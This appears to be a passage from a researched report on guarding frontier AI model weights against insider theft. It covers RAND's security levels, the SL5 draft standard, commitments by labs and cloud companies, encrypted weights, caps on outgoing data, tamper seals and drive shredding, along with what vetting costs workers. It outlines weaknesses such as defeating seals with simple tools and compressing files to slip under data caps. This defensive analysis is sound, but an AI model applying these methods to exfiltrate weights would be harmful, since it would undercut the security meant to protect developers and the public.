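| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state services | Occasional integrity tests of employees | More guards, a detailed log of all access, no devices near the weights |
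| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Protection equivalent to that for top-secret intelligence | Supervision of everyone who enters, routine device inspections |

RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2, although that level does not cover them. A laboratory could therefore meet SL2 and still lack adequate protection against a bribed technician. SL3 is the first level to cover insiders, and it also covers suppliers, including those that provide air conditioners.

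The experts largely agreed about the lower security levels but not the upper ones. Some thought SL3 was enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, with some saying the weights could not be secure unless that number fell to the low tens. RAND concluded that SL5 was not yet achievable and would probably need help from the national security agencies.

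The report covers only the theft of weights, not sabotage or the theft of training methods. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers training methods, with 44 ways of attack and a separate set of five levels. Methods are harder to protect than weights because some of them can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Cleaners and guards could therefore learn secrets that they could never get from a drive. RAND thinks most leading developers may already follow the practices of the lower levels.

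### The draft standard for SL5

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025, is trying to turn RAND's highest security level into detailed rules that laboratories could meet by 2028 or 2029. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), its first draft, has a laboratory close to fully automated research as a main use case. The rules are meant to protect against an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The acknowledgements include security chiefs from Anthropic and OpenAI, though this does not mean they endorse the draft.

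The draft applies the nuclear two-person rule to the computer halls. Any room with network access to the protected models is a "Red Zone." It should have no windows where possible and must be behind double doors with controlled entry. Cameras, microphones and wireless devices are banned inside. Only people at the highest of five vetting levels may enter without an escort, and two of them must be present at all times. Everyone else, including vendors, needs a continuous escort from that level, who must log what they do.

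The extra labor may cost less than one would expect. Meta's Llama 3 training run had about eight interruptions a day on 16,000 processors. If the number grew in proportion, a cluster of 100,000 would have about 49. If each needed a repair with a second technician present for an hour, the site would need

49 hours × 7 days ÷ 40 hours a week ≈ 9 extra full-time technicians

This leaves out routine maintenance, but it also counts software faults that nobody has to fix by hand. At $100,000 each, nine technicians would cost less than a quarter of the $4.8 million lost when such a cluster sits idle for a day. Finding enough people who can pass the highest level of vetting is probably harder than paying them.

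Under the vetting in Thiergart and colleagues' draft, all staff would fill in a private version of the government's long background questionnaire, and investigators would interview references for the top two levels. Companies would repeat the screening every 13 to 18 months, depending on the level. But a company cannot search intelligence files, and Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting can ever be good enough against a state.

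Official standards are at an earlier stage, and a laboratory that wants to prove its sites are safe has several drafts to choose from but no settled standard. Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a study of gaps in the existing rules, includes sophisticated insiders among the threats to AI data centers. In July 2026 NIST (2026), the US standards agency, held a workshop with talks on the SL5 draft, a RAND standard for SL3, and a framework from the government's own AI standards center. NIST has also drafted guidance that lists insiders among the threats, according to the law firm Wiley's summary, *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*.

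### What laboratories and cloud companies promise

Anthropic weakened its rules on insiders shortly before they took effect. On May 14, 2025, eight days before activating its "ASL-3" safeguards for models that might help someone build weapons of mass destruction, the company changed a footnote in its policy. The security standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats it covered. According to Anthropic (2026), the new footnote excluded both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised ones. A technician working for a foreign intelligence service would therefore be excluded.

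Under the standard, Anthropic still committed to protecting against corporate espionage teams. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, an online forum post, argues that these must include teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. That would be a problem for Anthropic because Amazon and Google supply many of its computers, so their staff have physical access to the machines.

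*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens by presenting Anthropic's policy as a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the older policy tied each level of capability to the protections required. The 2026 version separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

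Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has its strongest language about insiders in its recommendations for the industry. Once AI can replace a company's researchers or dramatically speed up progress, the policy says, a developer should show that even malicious insiders with the highest access could not significantly increase the danger of a catastrophe. This would probably require controls on employees and contractors, including the chief executive. The policy also recommends security roughly in line with RAND's SL4. Anthropic states that it cannot commit to these recommendations unilaterally. Some of its commitments depend on its competitors and are meant to keep it in line with the recommendations when it can be confident that other developers are following them too. It also promises to delay development if necessary while it has a clear lead in highly capable models.

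The company's own plans for that stage include ambitious research into security. It also plans to log all critical development work and have AI systems search the logs for suspicious behavior by staff. For the weapons risks, it plans to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections. Its stated ambition now covers sophisticated insiders, but it does not commit to stopping them in its firm plans. The reference to contractors concerns people who might misuse the models, which is a different problem from an electrician with physical access to equipment.

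Anthropic had described some more practical measures in non-binding plans in October 2024. Staff would get only temporary access to the weights, with another person's approval, and fake weights would serve as bait. Specialists would also search the premises for hidden electronics, such as the recorder someone planted in OpenAI's conference room.

OpenAI discussed data-center insiders in a May 2024 article on secure infrastructure for advanced AI. It expected the industry's AI data centers to need two-person rules, bans on carrying data-bearing devices in or out, and requirements to destroy data, but it did not promise these measures at any particular site. Its April 2025 Preparedness Framework lists more general controls, such as limited access, monitoring and outside audits.

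Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 uses RAND's levels, recommending security in line with SL3 for models that substantially accelerate AI research and SL4 for those that can fully automate it. SL3 includes insiders, so the recommendation extends to them, but DeepMind says its value depends on other developers doing the same. Google also runs its own data centers, so it can set rules for their technicians more easily than a laboratory that rents space can.

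At rented sites, the cloud company's rules matter more than the laboratory's. Amazon's cloud division says that its staff must apply for access to a data center for a stated reason and a limited time. An approved employee must request access for outside workers, and authorized staff escort them. Amazon also tells customers that its operators cannot log in to its newer servers and read customer data. This helps protect against a corrupt administrator, but not against someone who attaches a device to the hardware.

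An escort can become a formality, as happened at Microsoft. In July 2025 the news organization ProPublica reported that engineers in China were helping to maintain Microsoft's cloud systems for the Defense Department. American "digital escorts" with security clearances entered the commands for them. Many escorts lacked the skill to tell whether a command was harmful, so they served as a second person without meeting the older nuclear requirement that this person understand the task. Microsoft stopped using China-based engineers for this work within days of the report.

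Operators seem to be paying more attention to physical access. AFCOM, a data-center trade association, cites a survey in which 84 percent of respondents had recently changed their physical security requirements, often by vetting vendors and contractors more thoroughly. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that 61 percent of surveyed professionals now consider physical security a leading threat, up from 40 percent in 2024. Neither figure is specific to insiders, and the first would include changes such as better fencing.

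The SL5 draft covers contractors most fully. Under it, the main contractor must pass the security requirements down to its subcontractors and check even fourth- and fifth-tier suppliers. But the draft is voluntary, and a laboratory would still need its cloud company to agree.

### Encrypting the weights

Technical measures can reduce the number of people a laboratory has to trust. With encrypted weights, a careful system works roughly like this:

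1. The laboratory encrypts the file and keeps the key in a separate protected device.
2. A server that needs the model sends the device a signed report on its hardware and software.
3. The device compares the report with a list of approved machines. For sensitive operations, two people also have to approve the request.
4. The device sends the key in a form that only that server's AI processor can open.
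5. The processor decrypts the weights in its own memory and encrypts whatever leaves it.

Software can require two people's approval, but splitting the key is stronger. If the key is a number *k*, one custodian receives a random number *r* and the other receives *k* − *r*, wrapping around if it falls below zero. Neither number alone reveals anything about the key, and adding them restores it. But if either custodian loses his number, the key is gone, so the laboratory must either make backups that someone could steal or risk losing the model.

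The processor still has to work on unencrypted weights, and devices costing less than $1,000 have broken the protections that current servers rely on. Thiergart and colleagues want an AI processor that can shut out the rest of the server on its own, which Nvidia's Blackwell processors cannot yet do. Designers have to add the missing features before a chip goes into production, so a laboratory that asks for them today will wait years.

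### Limiting outgoing data

A limit on outgoing data uses the size of the weights against the thief. In the SL5 draft, computers that hold the weights sit in a closed area, and hardware caps the amount of data that can leave it, even if nobody notices the theft. Suppose the laboratory wants copying a 1.05-terabyte model, the size of Mistral Large 4, to take a year. The cap would be

1.05 trillion bytes ÷ 31.5 million seconds ≈ 33,000 bytes per second

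That is plenty for a small research team reading text. If 30,000 agents shared it, the number on Anthropic's main internal platform, each would get about one byte a second, or a word every five or six seconds. Thiergart and colleagues suggest keeping the agents' reasoning inside the closed area and sending out only results, or plans that less capable models outside could carry out. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful, while others thought they would not work and would badly disrupt legitimate use.

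Compression weakens the limit too, since a thief who shrinks the file to a quarter of its size needs only three months. He could stay under the limit and hide his traffic among ordinary results, much as Smirnov stayed within the permitted loss of uranium. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes links whose hardware can carry data in only one direction, but a model that serves users must still send its answers out.

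None of this stops someone from carrying a drive out of the building. The SL5 draft may create more drives worth stealing, because it bans direct network links between the closed areas at different sites, and staff would have to move large files on encrypted drives instead. A thief would still need the key to read a drive, but the laboratory would have to account for every drive on every journey.

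### Seals, sensors and shredders

Tamper protection is meant to guard against a technician who opens a machine. The simplest kind is a numbered seal that breaks when someone lifts the lid. More elaborate devices contain a fine mesh of wires and erase their keys if anyone cuts it. Thiergart and colleagues propose extending this kind of protection to every part of an AI processor that handles unencrypted data, and having staff periodically inspect critical hardware, with X-rays if necessary.

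Seals are cheap but often easy to defeat. A team at Los Alamos tested more than 200 kinds and found that a practiced person could defeat them quickly with simple tools. Sensors that erase cryptographic keys when they detect tampering are harder to defeat, but they can go off during an ordinary repair, and a saboteur could trigger them to stop the machine. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* argues that defenses against the most capable states, including work to harden AI chips, remain underfunded.

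Failed drives also need safeguards, because technicians have a legitimate reason to remove them. In a sound procedure, the technician scans the failed drive's serial number and puts the drive in a locked bin. Two people then take the bin to an on-site shredder and check each drive off against the log. A site with 20,000 drives and a 1.5 percent annual failure rate has to destroy 300 a year. At $1,000 each, those drives would have cost $300,000, but most failed drives have little resale value, so the site mainly loses the warranty refund.

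The usual weakness is the contractor who takes the drives away. The bank Morgan Stanley hired a moving company with no experience in destroying data to dispose of thousands of drives and servers. Some ended up at an internet auction with customers' data still on them, and in 2022 the bank agreed to pay a $35 million penalty to the US securities regulator. Encryption is a good second defense, but only if the model weights were never on an unencrypted machine. In *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker said some developers' weights were still on researchers' laptops.

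### What the safeguards cost the workers

Strict vetting usually means asking about nationality and relatives. Nationality seems a poor guide in the older cases, since Greenglass, Koval, Johnson, Walker, Boyce and Lonetree were all Americans by birth. Questions about family would have been more useful, because Greenglass's relatives recruited him and Koval's parents lived in the Soviet Union. But the Tesla employee who reported the bribe was a Russian immigrant, and a company that refused to hire Russian immigrants would have turned him away.

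Suspicion based on origin can also do serious harm. In December 1999 the FBI arrested Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born scientist at Los Alamos, after an espionage investigation. He spent nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement, before prosecutors dropped 58 of 59 counts and the judge apologized to him. American law also limits companies' freedom to exclude non-citizens on their own initiative. In 2023 General Motors paid a $365,000 penalty after the Justice Department accused it of discriminating against non-citizens while trying to comply with export controls. A laboratory that wants to hire only citizens for its server rooms would generally need a law, regulation or government contract that requires it.

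Thorough checks also take time. In 2018 the US government had a backlog of about 725,000 background investigations, and a top-secret clearance often took more than a year. If a site with 500 workers replaced 30 percent of them each year and each check took six months, about 75 posts at any time would be vacant or filled by people who needed an escort. Applicants for technicians' jobs can seldom wait that long without pay. The SL5 draft would allow provisional access with extra safeguards, which helps applicants but lets them into the building before their checks are complete.

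Continuous scrutiny can also discourage workers from admitting problems. Under the draft, people at the middle level and above must report foreign contacts, and those at the higher levels must also report their travel. Someone who expects to lose his job for admitting a gambling debt or a relative's arrest abroad may keep quiet, and a recruiter could use the secret against him. Employers can reduce this risk by responding to most admissions with help or a temporary transfer.

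Secrecy rules may also stop workers from reporting the laboratory's own misconduct, and Veerman's arrest shows that even a report in the employer's interest can harm the worker who makes it. Anthropic promises its staff an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of its safety policy and protection from retaliation. It also promises that their contracts will not stop them from raising safety concerns publicly. A guard or electrician who works for another company may have no such reporting channel. California's 2025 law on frontier AI gives its main whistleblower protections to employees who assess or manage the most serious safety risks, which leaves out most server technicians and guards.
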